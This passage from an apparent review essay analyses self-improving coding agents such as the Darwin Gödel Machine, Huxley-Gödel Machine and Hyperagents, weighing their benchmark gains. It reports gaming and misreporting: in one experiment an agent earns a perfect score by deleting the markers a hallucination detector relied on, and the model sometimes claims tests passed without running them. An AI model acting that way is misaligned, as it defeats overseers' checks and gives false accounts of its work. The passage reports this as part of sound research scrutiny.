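Such a change can be as small as editing a name. In the printed solvers, each call to a model includes the model's name as a setting, and replacing that name sends the question to a different model. The name is part of the scaffold Σ, but editing it swaps one set of weights θ for another. Both models stay fixed and neither is trained, so a rule that covers only training would not cover the change. It would still be wrong to say that the same model had improved, because a different model was giving the answers.

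On MGSM and MMLU, GPT-4o with a simple prompt comes within a point of the unrestricted agent, so the rest of the scaffold seems to have added almost nothing. The agent is ahead by about six points on GPQA and about seven on DROP. The scaffold could account for some of that lead, but the two sets of tests used different prompts and selections of questions, and the GPQA score has a three-point margin of error.

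### Replacing the model with a search program

In the Game of 24, a player must make 24 from four numbers using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. With 4, 7, 8 and 8, for example, one solution is (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4. The Gödel Agent's first solver called a language model to get the answer. After failing six times to improve this solver, the agent deleted that call and wrote an ordinary search program, which solved every problem.

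The program picks two of the numbers, combines them with one of the four operations, and puts the result back with the remaining numbers. It repeats this until one number is left and checks whether that number is 24. The first step has 12 ordered pairs and four operations, which makes 48 options. The second has 24 and the third has eight. Four numbers therefore allow at most 48 × 24 × 8 = 9,216 sequences, and a computer can try them all in a fraction of a second.

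The agent reached 100% with fixed weights only because its solver no longer used any weights. The solver would do equally well with a much weaker language model, or with none. The result shows that rewriting a scaffold can give an agent an ability that its model lacks, if the designer can write that ability as a program. It is not evidence that GPT-3.5 or any other model became better at the game. Writing the program was easy for a game with simple rules and few possibilities. The keyword program for MGSM took the same approach to questions in ordinary language, where a few lines of code cannot cover what people might write.

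In other runs, the agent kept the language model and improved the code around it. Checking the model's answers with code raised accuracy by more than 10%, and retrying with additional information raised it by more than 15%. Yin and colleagues also compared several starting points, including a prompt that deliberately produced answers in the wrong format. Weaker starting points led to larger gains, though some of those gains were only repairs. In this comparison, the agent never surpassed Tree of Thoughts, the hand-designed search method.

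The agent also edited its learning algorithm, adding more detailed error reports, better logs and a way to run several optimisations in parallel. These changes could plausibly make the agent better at improving itself, but Yin and colleagues do not report testing whether they made later rounds more productive.

### A strong designer and a weak worker

Even in the restricted tests, the claim that a model improved itself is questionable, because two models were involved. According to the appendix on the Gödel Agent's experiments, GPT-4o wrote the changes and GPT-3.5 ran the resulting solvers, as in ADAS. The program does rewrite itself, but GPT-4o runs its learning algorithm I and GPT-3.5 runs its policy π. A better way of getting mathematics answers out of GPT-3.5 does not make GPT-4o any better at rewriting code.

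A stronger designer can pass knowledge to a weaker worker through the code. Sometimes the knowledge is only a general method, such as taking a vote. It can also be specific, as in the MMLU solver, which includes a question about an Austin Powers film and its answer among its worked examples. At the extreme, as in the Game of 24, the designer writes a complete solution, so the worker has nothing to do.

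Developers often use distillation, training a small model on a larger one's outputs, to store the larger model's knowledge in the small model's weights. Scaffold rewriting keeps the knowledge outside the weights, as text and code that the agent reuses for each question.

Only so much can pass this way, because a few dozen lines of code cannot contain the answers to 800 unseen mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 still had to work out most of the answers itself. With the same weights, it was evidently capable of more than the hand-designed agents had shown. But this does not mean that GPT-3.5 could have found the better scaffolds. In STOP, where it had to write the changes as well as use them, the average score fell.

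Whether an agent redesigns itself or is redesigned matters for recursive self-improvement. If the agent's gains depend on a stronger designer, they stop when the designer can write nothing more that the agent can use. Being redesigned does not make the agent able to design the next stage itself.

Using a weak worker also left more room for improvement. GPT-4o gets about 90% on MGSM with a simple prompt, so with GPT-4o in both roles the gain could have been about ten points at most. Newer models leave even less room, and OpenAI now considers both MGSM and DROP saturated, meaning they no longer distinguish well between its newer models.

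One result from ADAS largely avoids this confound. In the ARC transfer test, Hu and colleagues ran the agents with the same version of GPT-4o that had designed them. GPT-4o solved 37.0% of the puzzles with a scaffold it had written, compared with 23.0% with the best hand-designed scaffold. A stronger designer cannot explain that gain, although GPT-3.5's scores guided the search, and the caveats about extra attempts and the choice of agents still apply.

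### One model in both roles

Later studies tried small models as both designer and worker. In *From Frontier to Frugal*, Akbar, Qu and colleagues ran the Gödel Agent with Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion weights. They had to instruct the model to keep looking for improvements in every round so that it would not stop as soon as its performance looked satisfactory. The agent's score rose from 75.3% to 76.6% on MGSM, a gain small enough to be chance, and from 77.1% to 79.7% on MMLU.

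Akbar and colleagues point out that these higher starting scores left less room for gains. Comparing the share of errors each agent eliminated helps account for this. On MMLU, Qwen3-4B eliminated 11% of its errors, and the original pair of GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 eliminated 16%, measured from the chain-of-thought score. On MGSM, the shares were 5% and 50%. Less room for gains therefore cannot explain most of the difference on MGSM. The stronger designer or the unusually low baseline in the original comparison could.

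The same researchers had more success with GEPA, a method that rewrites only the prompt. GEPA keeps several prompts, each the best on at least one validation question, and develops new ones from them. When Claude Haiku 3, a small model from Anthropic, both wrote the prompts and answered the questions, its MGSM score rose from 67% to an average of about 75% over three runs. The new prompts included instructions to work out what a non-English problem meant before calculating, and warnings about common mistakes. So a model can benefit from instructions it wrote itself, without a stronger model to supply the knowledge. Claude Haiku 4.5, which started at 93%, gained only about one point.

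The Gödel Agent itself did poorly with a different small model. In *POLARIS*, Kakade, Srivastava and Karande (2026) tested it with Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion weights, on MGSM, DROP, GPQA and a test of judging creative writing. Only one of 40 runs improved the test score. Many runs crashed for lack of memory, because the agent keeps long records of earlier rounds and the researchers had only two graphics cards. When they shortened the records, fewer runs crashed, but the agent repeated itself and tried to call tools that did not exist.

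Their own system, POLARIS, guides the model through smaller steps. The model first diagnoses three to five failed questions, then condenses the diagnoses into one or two general strategies, and finally writes a short patch for each strategy. With Qwen2.5-7B still in both roles, 35 of 80 runs improved the test score. The best run on each benchmark beat five-answer voting by 4% to 9% in relative terms, so a typical run gained less. People had designed much of this procedure, and that seems to have made up for some of the small model's weaknesses as a designer.

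Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *PACE* that most methods of this kind still assume a leading model is available to diagnose failures and propose changes. Some newer systems separate the designer from the worker and also train the designer. In *FlowSteer* (2026), one model learns through reinforcement learning to design a sequence of steps for each task, and a separate model carries them out. Training changes the designer's weights but not the worker's, and the worker affects training only through the score its answers earn.

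## What did the Darwin Gödel Machine do, and what did it gain?

Hu, Lu and Clune, who created ADAS, then helped build the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM). The DGM's agents fix bugs in software, and an agent's scaffold is also software, so they can work on their own code. Zhang and colleagues started from the seed agent with the whole-file editor and ran two separate 80-round experiments, one on SWE-bench Verified and one on Polyglot.

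### One round of the loop

The archive at first contains only the seed. Each round picks a parent from the archive, and the chance of picking agent i is proportional to a weight:

wᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(αᵢ − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + nᵢ)

Here αᵢ is the share of tasks the agent solves, and nᵢ is the number of its children that can still edit code. The first factor is larger for agents with high scores, and the second is larger for agents with few such children. For example, a childless agent that solves half the tasks has a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of a childless agent that solves 20%. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05 and the two are about equally likely to be picked. No weight is zero, so even a weak agent can become a parent.

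OpenAI's o1, not the parent, chooses what to improve. Zhang and colleagues used o1 because it reasoned better than other models of the time. o1 reads the parent's code, the log of a task that the parent failed, the patch (the set of code changes) that the parent submitted, and the benchmark's hidden tests with their results. It then chooses one improvement and describes it as a GitHub issue, the kind of request that developers file on a software project. The parent therefore receives the request in the same form as a SWE-bench task, and makes the change on a copy of its own code.

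Showing o1 the hidden tests created a risk that it would suggest building the answers into the agent. In the prompt, Zhang and colleagues told o1 to propose only improvements that would help on any project, and they found no sign of memorised solutions in the logs and code changes. The prompt also included practical advice, such as not forcing the agent to use a particular tool and avoiding loops that might never end.

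Testing is expensive, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new agent in stages. On SWE-bench, an agent first attempts 10 tasks to check that it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. An agent that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive then attempts another 140, which gives a more reliable score based on all 200. Testing on Polyglot stopped at 50 tasks.

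Every agent that runs and can still edit code enters the archive, however low its score. In the SWE-bench run, 51.3% of the new agents qualified. The system discarded the rest because an agent that cannot edit code cannot modify itself again.

### What it could not change

The agents could rewrite their own prompts, tools and control code. They could not change the rule for choosing parents, the management of the archive or the diagnosis by o1. Zhang and colleagues kept the search procedure fixed because of their limited computing budget. Judging a change to the search could take a whole new search, rather than the one round of testing needed to judge a change to a tool.

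The weights of every model also stayed fixed. The paper and *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary by Sakana AI, where several of the researchers worked, both describe letting agents rewrite their own training as an idea for the future.

### Scores after 80 rounds

The best agent scored 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, up from 20.0% for the seed agent. The agents used the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet both to fix bugs and to modify themselves. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

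The 50.0% score comes from 200 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. SWE-bench draws on 12 Python projects, but these 200 tasks come from only three. About three quarters are from the web framework Django, and the rest are from the documentation tool Sphinx and the astronomy library Astropy.

On Polyglot, OpenAI's o3-mini attempted the tasks, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet still made the modifications. The score on the 50 tasks used in the search rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. On the full benchmark, the seed scored 14.2% and the best agent scored 30.7%. A smaller gain is to be expected there, because the search had picked the agent that did best on those 50 tasks. Zhang and colleagues did not report a full-benchmark score for SWE-bench.

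On SWE-bench, the DGM's best agent solved two fewer tasks than OpenHands, a human-built agent that scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks with the same version of Claude. OpenHands was the best open-source agent whose SWE-bench results the benchmark's team had reproduced by April 2025. On Polyglot, the DGM's best agent did far better than Aider, a popular coding agent that people had developed and tested on that benchmark for over a year.

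### The six changes behind the best SWE-bench agent

An appendix prints the code of each change between the seed and the best agent:

1. The agent checks its patch before finishing. If the patch is empty or changes only test files, the agent starts again, up to three attempts in all.
2. The editor can show a range of lines instead of the whole file.
3. The editor replaces a passage of text instead of the whole file. It refuses if the passage does not appear in the file or appears more than once.
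4. If the conversation grows too long for the model, the agent has the model summarise all but the last two messages and continues from the summary.
5. The agent writes up to three patches, runs the project's existing tests on each, and has a model choose the best one.
6. Each new attempt sees the earlier patches and their test results. The agent submits the patch with the best test score and asks a model to choose only if there is a tie.

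Most of these changes remove an obstacle or add a check rather than supply knowledge about particular bugs. That may be why so many of them help on other projects.

The fifth change was also less inventive than it sounds. It calls one function to choose between patches and others to run the existing tests, but none of the six changes defines these functions, so the seed's code must already have contained them. The seed's bug-fixing routine did not use these human-written functions until the DGM connected them. The DGM also increased the computation used for each bug, since the new agent makes up to three full attempts where the seed made one.

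Twice in this line of descent, in rounds 4 and 56, a new agent scored lower than its parent. Zhang and colleagues do not give a score for every step, but the third change produced agent 24. If the numbering follows the rounds, the first drop came with the patch check or the line viewer, and the second with one of the last three changes. None of these changes looks harmful, and the drops may have been chance, since each task in a 60-task test is worth 1.7 points. The best agent descends from both lower-scoring agents, which a system that kept only improvements would have discarded.

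### Two attempts at a better editor

Agent 24 was a turning point in the run, and many later agents descended from it. Agent 6 had earlier tried to solve the same problem with a different editor, but it scored only 23.3%, compared with 40.5% for agent 24.

The code suggests several reasons. Agent 6 kept whole-file replacement as the default and added two other ways of editing, by line number and by piece of text. The second replaces every occurrence, including any that should have stayed the same. Before saving either new kind of edit, the editor compares the file's first three and last three lines with the old ones, and rejects the edit if either group has changed too much. This check was meant to protect the surrounding code, but it will usually block something as ordinary as adding a function to the end of a file.

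Agent 24 has a simpler editor. It can only create new files or replace one exact passage with another, so the model cannot overwrite a file by accident.

Zhang and colleagues use the pair to show how much the implementation of an idea matters. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of implementation, because agent 24 had also inherited the patch check and the line viewer, while agent 6 had built on the seed's original editor.

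### What changed on Polyglot

The Polyglot run separately produced similar changes. Its best agent makes up to three attempts at a task, runs tests after each one and shows the results to the model before the next attempt. The agent's editor can show a range of lines, replace a passage, insert text and undo the last edit. A later change made the test reports more detailed, with pass rates, error messages and recommendations for the next attempt.

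The winning code still contained mistakes. One change made the insert command place new text after the chosen line instead of before it. Since the lowest line number the command accepts is one, it can no longer insert text at the top of a file. The test reports for some languages count every "ok" as a pass, so "not ok" counts as both a pass and a failure. Selection by benchmark score does not remove such faults if the agent can work around them or if other changes offset them.

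### Transfer to other models and benchmarks

If the improvements only suited one model or one set of tasks, they should disappear when either changes. Zhang and colleagues tested this by running the seed and the best agents in new settings without further evolution.

| Agent evolved on | Tested on | Model | Seed | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
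| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | o3-mini (original) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 24.5% |

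The agent evolved on SWE-bench transferred well to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model not used in the search. It gained 40.5 points over the seed with that model, more than it had with the original one. In the seed's scaffold, the newer model had scored one point lower than the older one. Anyone who compared the two models only in that scaffold would have seen no progress, which is the mistake Zelikman and colleagues had warned about.

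The same agent also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a benchmark it had never encountered. Its gain there was about nine tenths of what the DGM achieved by evolving an agent on Polyglot directly.

Transfer in the other direction was much weaker. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, a gain of 4.5 points, while the agent evolved on SWE-bench gained 30. Zhang and colleagues argue that Polyglot's single-file tasks and SWE-bench's larger projects need different scaffolds. But both agents had a line viewer, passage replacement and several attempts, so these features alone do not explain the gap. The Polyglot agent may have done worse because its editor could still replace whole files. Agent 6 kept that option too and also did poorly on SWE-bench, while agent 24 removed it. Zhang and colleagues did not report testing this explanation.

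The Polyglot agent also raised other models' scores only slightly, by 1.3 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.2 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues count these results as evidence that the improvements generalise across models, but gains this small are weak evidence.

The seed agent scored 32.0% on Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, more than the evolved agent scored with o3-mini after 80 rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also wrote all the changes in the o3-mini run, so, as with the Gödel Agent, much of the gain may have come from a stronger model compensating for a weaker one. This objection applies less to the SWE-bench result, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet both wrote the changes and did the tasks, although o1 still chose what to work on.

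Zhang and colleagues also ran the DGM on Polyglot's Python tasks alone. The resulting agent did about as well on other languages, such as Rust and C++, as an agent evolved on all the languages, so the improvements were evidently not specific to Python.

### A perfect score without a solution

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the DGM to find a scaffold that prevented Claude 3.5 Sonnet from making up tool results. When its context grew long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without using the tool. For instance, it might report that all tests had passed when it had never run them.

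To detect false reports of tool use, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to the record whenever the model really used a tool. If the model produced the same markers in its own text, it was imitating a tool call. An agent earned up to one point for avoiding this. Once it did, it could earn up to one more for using tools in every call to the model. The researchers averaged the score over three SWE-bench tasks.

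In 150 rounds, one agent reached 1.67 out of 2 through real improvements, including keeping better records of tool use and removing invented results. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes, but it still made false reports. It got that score by deleting the markers the detector relied on, despite an instruction to leave them alone.

Zhang and colleagues hid the detection code from the agents during self-modification, and this kind of cheating was more common when they did not hide it. They caught the deleted markers because the archive records every code change, but someone still had to inspect the changes despite the perfect score. They report no harmful or malicious behaviour in the main runs. All the agents ran in isolated environments with time limits.

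### Where SWE-bench scores stand now

Newer models have far surpassed the DGM's 50%. Claude Opus 5 solved 97.0% of the full benchmark as of September 2026, according to *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) by Vals AI, a company that tests models. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because the scores have saturated.

Its tests used a scaffold at least as plain as the DGM's seed, with a shell as the only tool. Models can view and edit parts of files through shell commands, so they do not need a separate editor. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved only 20% of the tasks with the seed, which also had a shell. More elaborate scaffolds do not always help newer models. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% with the plain scaffold and 76.4% with Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. Zhang and colleagues had noted that simpler scaffolds were becoming sufficient on coding benchmarks because models were improving. They still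 expected harder tasks to require things that cannot be built into a model, such as external memory and parallel work.

The benchmark has also lost much of its value. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently. In 59.4% of them, engineers found serious flaws, such as tests that require a function name the bug report never mentions. OpenAI also found that every leading model it probed had memorised parts of some tasks or their solutions. All four of its examples are among the 200 tasks that the DGM used.

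OpenAI probed newer models than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so its results do not show that the DGM's agents relied on memory. Even if they did, memory alone would not explain the gain, because the seed and the best agent had the same weights. Memory could explain part of the gain if extra attempts gave the model more chances to recall a fix.

OpenAI instead recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has harder tasks in several programming languages. When it came out in 2025, the best models solved about 23% of its public tasks, according to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*. LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Pro*, a page that tracks published results, lists a score of 93.0% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

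### Is a better coder a better self-modifier?

The DGM's scores show that its agents became better at fixing bugs. That counts as recursive self-improvement only if the agents also became better at improving themselves. Zhang and colleagues state as a key assumption that higher benchmark scores indicate better coding ability, and therefore a better ability to self-modify. Sakana AI goes further in its summary and treats the higher scores as showing that the system had become better at improving itself.

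The assumption is most plausible for the SWE-bench run. In that run, the same model modifies the agent's code and fixes bugs in other people's code, and both tasks involve reading a written request and editing an existing Python project.

But self-improvement also requires working out which changes are worth making, and o1 did that in every round, not the agent. The agents could therefore have become excellent programmers without getting any better at choosing what to program. Zhang and colleagues say that nothing fundamental prevents an agent from doing its own diagnosis.

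The link is even weaker on Polyglot. Each scaffold ran on o3-mini when it was scored, but on Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the agent modified itself. By the end, the score with o3-mini had risen by 16.5 points on the full benchmark. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent scored only 1.3 points higher than the seed.

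## Can the method of self-improvement itself improve?

The DGM favours parents with high benchmark scores because Zhang and colleagues assumed that an agent that writes better code will also be better at rewriting itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption by checking whether high-scoring agents had better descendants.

### High scores and weak descendants

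A run of self-improvement produces a family tree, with the seed at the root and every other agent below the parent that wrote its code. Wang and colleagues compared each agent's own score with the best score among its descendants in the finished trees of two systems, the DGM and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA). SICA always modifies its best version so far.

On 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the correlation between the two scores was 0.29 for the DGM and 0.44 for SICA, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. On Polyglot, it was 0.38 for the DGM and 0.27 for SICA. Even the strongest correlation leaves about 80% of the variation in the descendants' best scores unexplained.

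Some of this mismatch comes from how the comparison works. The seed usually has one of the lowest scores, but every agent descends from it, so its best descendant is the best agent of the run. An agent created near the end may score well but have had little time to produce good descendants. Older agents will therefore tend to look productive however well they modify themselves. The weak correlations are a good reason not to choose parents by score alone, but they don't show that agents that code well are poor at rewriting themselves.

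### Choosing parents by their descendants

Biologists call an ancestor together with all its descendants a clade. Wang and colleagues define an agent's clade metaproductivity (CMP) as the score to expect from the best agent in its clade when the run ends:

CMP(a) = E[max U(a′) over all agents a′ in the final clade of a]

U is an agent's success rate on the tasks, and E is an average over the ways the rest of the run could go. CMP depends on the future, so their system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), estimates it from the results so far:

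estimated CMP(a) = tests passed by a's clade / tests taken by a's clade

Suppose one agent passes six of ten tests, but its three children pass three of ten each. Its clade has passed 15 of 40 tests, or 38%. Another agent passes four of ten, and its three children pass six of ten each, so its clade has passed 22 of 40, or 55%. A system that went by the agents' own scores would favour the first agent, while the HGM favours the second.

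Wang and colleagues prove that a system with access to the true CMP could reproduce the decisions of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The proof covers a simplified setting in which only the final agent matters, tests are repeatable, every modification uses the same amount of resources and proofs use none. The HGM only estimates CMP from past tests, so the theorem is a reason to use CMP but doesn't guarantee the HGM's results.

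At each step, the HGM either creates a new agent or tests an existing one on a single task. Its target after N tests is about N^0.6 agents, or about 55 after 800 tests. The DGM gives a promising new agent 60 tests straight away, and at that rate 800 tests would cover only 13 agents.

The HGM chooses a parent by Thompson sampling. It draws a random number for each agent from a distribution based on its clade's passes and failures, then picks the agent with the highest draw. Clades with few tests have wider distributions, so their agents can still be picked. The draws become less random as the budget runs out. The HGM chooses which agent to test in the same way, but uses the agent's own results instead of its clade's.

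Wang and colleagues gave all three systems the same seed, the same models and a limit of 800 tests. As in several earlier experiments, a stronger model wrote the changes and a weaker one did the tasks.

| System | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
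| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The HGM needed less than half the DGM's processor time on SWE-bench and about a seventh on Polyglot. Both had the same limit on tests, so the difference probably comes more from the HGM's parallel scheduling than from its choice of parents. The HGM's advantage in score is less certain, because it beat the DGM on SWE-bench by two tasks out of 60, with only one result per system.

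In a longer run, with 8,000 tests on all of SWE-bench Verified, the HGM raised GPT-5 mini's score from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tried the final agent on 207 tasks from a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, that the search had not used. It solved 40.1% of them, compared with 34.8% for the seed, and roughly matched SWE-agent, a leading human-built agent that solved 39.6% with the same model.

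### Telling a better improver from an easier start

High-scoring descendants do not prove that an agent was good at self-modification, because they also inherit its task-solving code, which may have been a good base for any improver to build on. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) illustrates the problem with two systems that both score zero. Any improver can raise the first system's score by 10 points and the second's by 80. If an early improver works on the first and a later one works on the second, the later one looks 70 points better even though the two improvers are equally good.

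A swap test compares an earlier and a later improver by giving both the same starting system and the same budget. Chen and colleagues examined 114 studies of self-improving systems, 26 of which claimed a better improver. Only four of the 26 made this comparison.

The test in which a discovered agent took over the rewriting in AIDE² came close to this. Srikanth and colleagues had the best agent from the first half of the run try to improve itself, and had the human-built agent that wrote it try to improve it too. Each made three runs of 50 steps. The average final scores were 0.780 for the discovered agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The discovered agent got close to its final score after about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the human-built one, but three runs each are too few to establish that it was faster.

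### Making the improver editable

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues let the agent rewrite the step that decides what to improve, which is fixed in the DGM. A hyperagent has a task agent, which carries out tasks, and an improver, which rewrites the whole program, including its own code. The improver can read the archive and all earlier test results.

The seed is deliberately crude. Its task agent calls the model once and returns the answer. Its improver has a shell, a file editor and a one-sentence prompt to modify any part of the code. The researchers ran each version five times and report the median.

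The Polyglot experiment used the same models and number of rounds as the DGM. With an editable improver, the score on the full benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, compared with a rise from 14.2% to 30.7% for the DGM. Making the improver editable therefore brought no clear advantage in coding, where the DGM's fixed instructions already suited the task.

The other experiments covered two very different tasks in the same run. In paper review, the agent reads an AI research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes a reward function, a formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour, and the robot learns by trial and error to raise that score. This training changes the robot's controller but not the language model. The agents practised writing rewards for walking forward, and in the final test they had to write one that would make the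 robot raise its body as high as possible.

| System | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0% | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0% | 0.0 |
| DGM with instructions rewritten by hand | 59.0% | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents, improver fixed | 0% | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0% | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents, full version | 71.0% | 0.372 |
| Human-built solution | 63.0% | 0.348 |

The human-built reward was based on the robot's height, so the robot learned to stand as tall as it could. It nearly always learned to jump when trained with the hyperagents' rewards.

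The seed's zeros in paper review exaggerate the gain. It failed because it did not give its answers in the required format, and guessing at random in the right format would score about 50%. Much of the rise to 71% therefore came from fixing the format, as Zhang and colleagues partly acknowledge.

The researchers compared the full system with a version whose improver was fixed, and concluded that the full system had become better at improving. The difference is statistically significant, but the fixed improver had a single-sentence prompt and was easy to beat. When people rewrote the DGM's instructions for the new tasks, it did about as well as the hyperagents, with no significant difference in either domain. The ablation (removing one part of a system to see what it contributes) shows that a hyperagent can replace a poor improver with an adequate one, which saves people the work of customising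 it, but not that the result is better than a procedure people design carefully.

Zhang and colleagues also let hyperagents change the rule for choosing parents, which started as random choice. The hyperagents reinvented well-known search formulas in every run but did not beat the researchers' handmade rule. Averaged over the two tasks, the median score was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the editable rule and 0.532 with the handmade rule. None of these differences was statistically significant.

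### Testing the improver on its own

The strongest evidence in *Hyperagents* comes from moving improvers to a job they had never seen, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues measured how much an improver M could raise the score of a task agent A within k attempts:

imp@k = best score among the k new task agents − score of A

They set k to 50 and kept M fixed, so it could not improve during the test. They chose which hyperagents to transfer by how much each one's descendants had improved on it, giving less weight to gains that came many generations later. Like CMP, this favours agents with good descendants over agents with high scores.

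The seed's improver achieved a median gain of 0, as did improvers from the hand-customised DGM runs, although those runs had done well on the tasks they were customised for. The transferred hyperagents raised the score from 0 to 63%.

A hyperagent also contains a task agent, which could have been the part that helped. To find out, the researchers reviewed the code changes behind each transferred hyperagent and removed those that affected one part or the other.

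| What they transferred | Gain in each of five runs (points) | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0, 1, 0, 0, 13 | 0 |
| Task agent only | 56, 10, 0, 0, 19 | 10 |
| Improver only | 66, 63, 57, 55, 62 | 62 |
| Both | 63, 63, 60, 54, 63 | 63 |

This comparison is a swap test except for the budget. The "neither" and "improver only" runs start with the same task agent and differ only in the improver, and the worst result with the evolved improver is far above the best result with the original. Neither starting conditions nor inherited task code can explain that gap, which is good evidence that a system with fixed weights produced a better improver.

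The evolved improvers had begun to record scores across versions and keep written notes on what had worked, which would help with almost any task. In one run, the improver noted that an early paper reviewer was the most accurate but rejected too many papers, and that a later one was better balanced. When a further change made the reviewer accept 94% of papers and its accuracy fell to 52%, the improver noted the overcorrection and wrote explicit rejection criteria.

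There are still reasons to be cautious about the size of the gain. The seed scored zero in mathematics grading because of another formatting failure, so an improver could gain many points by fixing the output. The experiment also compared a competent improver with an original that barely worked and was easy to beat. The researchers matched the number of attempts but not the computation, so an evolved improver could make more model calls per attempt.

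A system may also leave its improver unchanged even when it can edit it. *SelfImprove-Bench* (2026) tested hyperagents and two other self-improvement methods on six games and classified the changes that the systems kept. About 88% were to prompts and memory, 12% were to the code that runs the task agent, and none were to the improver or the improvement process. Some of the gains still carried over to other games, so transfer between tasks does not by itself show that the improver got better.

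### Better evidence, or no test scores

Other work from 2026 improves the procedure by changing how a system arrives at its edits. The DGM and the HGM show the agent one failed attempt at a time. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent compare attempts. In some rounds, the agent sees its own attempts at two different tasks and looks for a common weakness. In others, it sees how an agent from another branch of the family tree handled the same task and adapts the useful behaviour to its own code. The attempts are already in the archive, so comparing them requires no extra testing.

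Comparing failures narrows down the possible causes. Suppose a task depends on ten parts of the scaffold, one of which is faulty. If the task fails, any of the ten could be the cause. If another task fails for the same reason but shares only three of those parts, the fault must be in one of the three. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this in a simplified model. Their system raised the Polyglot score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model, from 50.8% to 93.3%. The same scaffold scored 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

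ELITE, the evaluation-free system from Ren and colleagues, bases each change on a limitation it finds in its current code. It compares the changes to find mechanisms that are duplicated, conflicting, unfinished or needlessly complex. It then rewrites the compatible mechanisms from scratch instead of merging the existing code.

On SWE-bench Pro, ELITE scored 2.7 points below the HGM's 88.3%, but took less than a third of the HGM's time and about a ninth of the DGM's. Without further changes, ELITE's final agent averaged 73.3% on SWE-bench Verified and 69.3% on Polyglot.

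*SelfSearch* (2026) describes another system that does not use task scores. Its agent records each self-modification and consults those records before making the next one, so it can learn from edits that went wrong. In principle, this could make the agent better at improving itself over time. But a higher task score at the end would not show that it had, because the same agent both performs the tasks and modifies itself.

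The scores for the Mendel Gödel Machine and ELITE are evidence of better task agents. Researchers, not the agents, improved on the DGM's procedure for producing them. During a run, each system still follows the rules people designed for choosing evidence and combining changes.

### Do the gains accelerate?

Self-improvement would speed up only if each improver produced a better improver, by a margin that grew each time. Chen and colleagues argue that showing this takes repeated swap tests along a run, with the later improver's advantage increasing each time. None of the studies above establishes this pattern.

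*RSIFlow* (2026) comes closest to answering this question. It describes a system in which a designer agent evolves along with the agents it designs, and it compares several versions of the designer on the same starting agent. The later versions did better. In one run, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the designer's model, task scores rose 24.4 points over five rounds, and 12.8 of those points came between the third round and the fifth. That looks like acceleration, but it covers very few rounds, and scores can also rise faster when an unchanged designer reaches a problem that is easier to fix.

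AIDE² shows no acceleration over a longer run. It accepted rewrites at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, so the last two together took 38 attempts. The number of accepted rewrites is also a poor measure of progress. Chen and colleagues calculate that if a system tries 99 useless changes and keeps any that beats the previous best on a noisy test, it will accept about four by luck. AIDE² accepted seven in its main run, four in another and two in a third. Luck alone would not explain its gains on separate benchmarks, but the number of accepted rewrites adds little to that evidence.

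*Hyperagents* reports the longest relevant experiment, in which Zhang and colleagues ran the full system on mathematics grading for 200 rounds and left the improver free to keep changing. Runs that started from transferred hyperagents reached 64%, and runs that started from the crude seed reached 61%, a difference that could be due to chance. They think the result supports the possibility of compounding, but it looks more like a head start that mattered less as the other runs caught up. The transferred hyperagents had already reached 63% after 50 rounds with their improvers fixed, so another 150 rounds and the freedom to edit the improver added about one point.

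Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. In their experiments, progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds. They suggest that the fixed tasks and scoring may be responsible, and that a system might go further if its tasks became harder as it improved.

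## How much of the measured gain comes from self-improvement?

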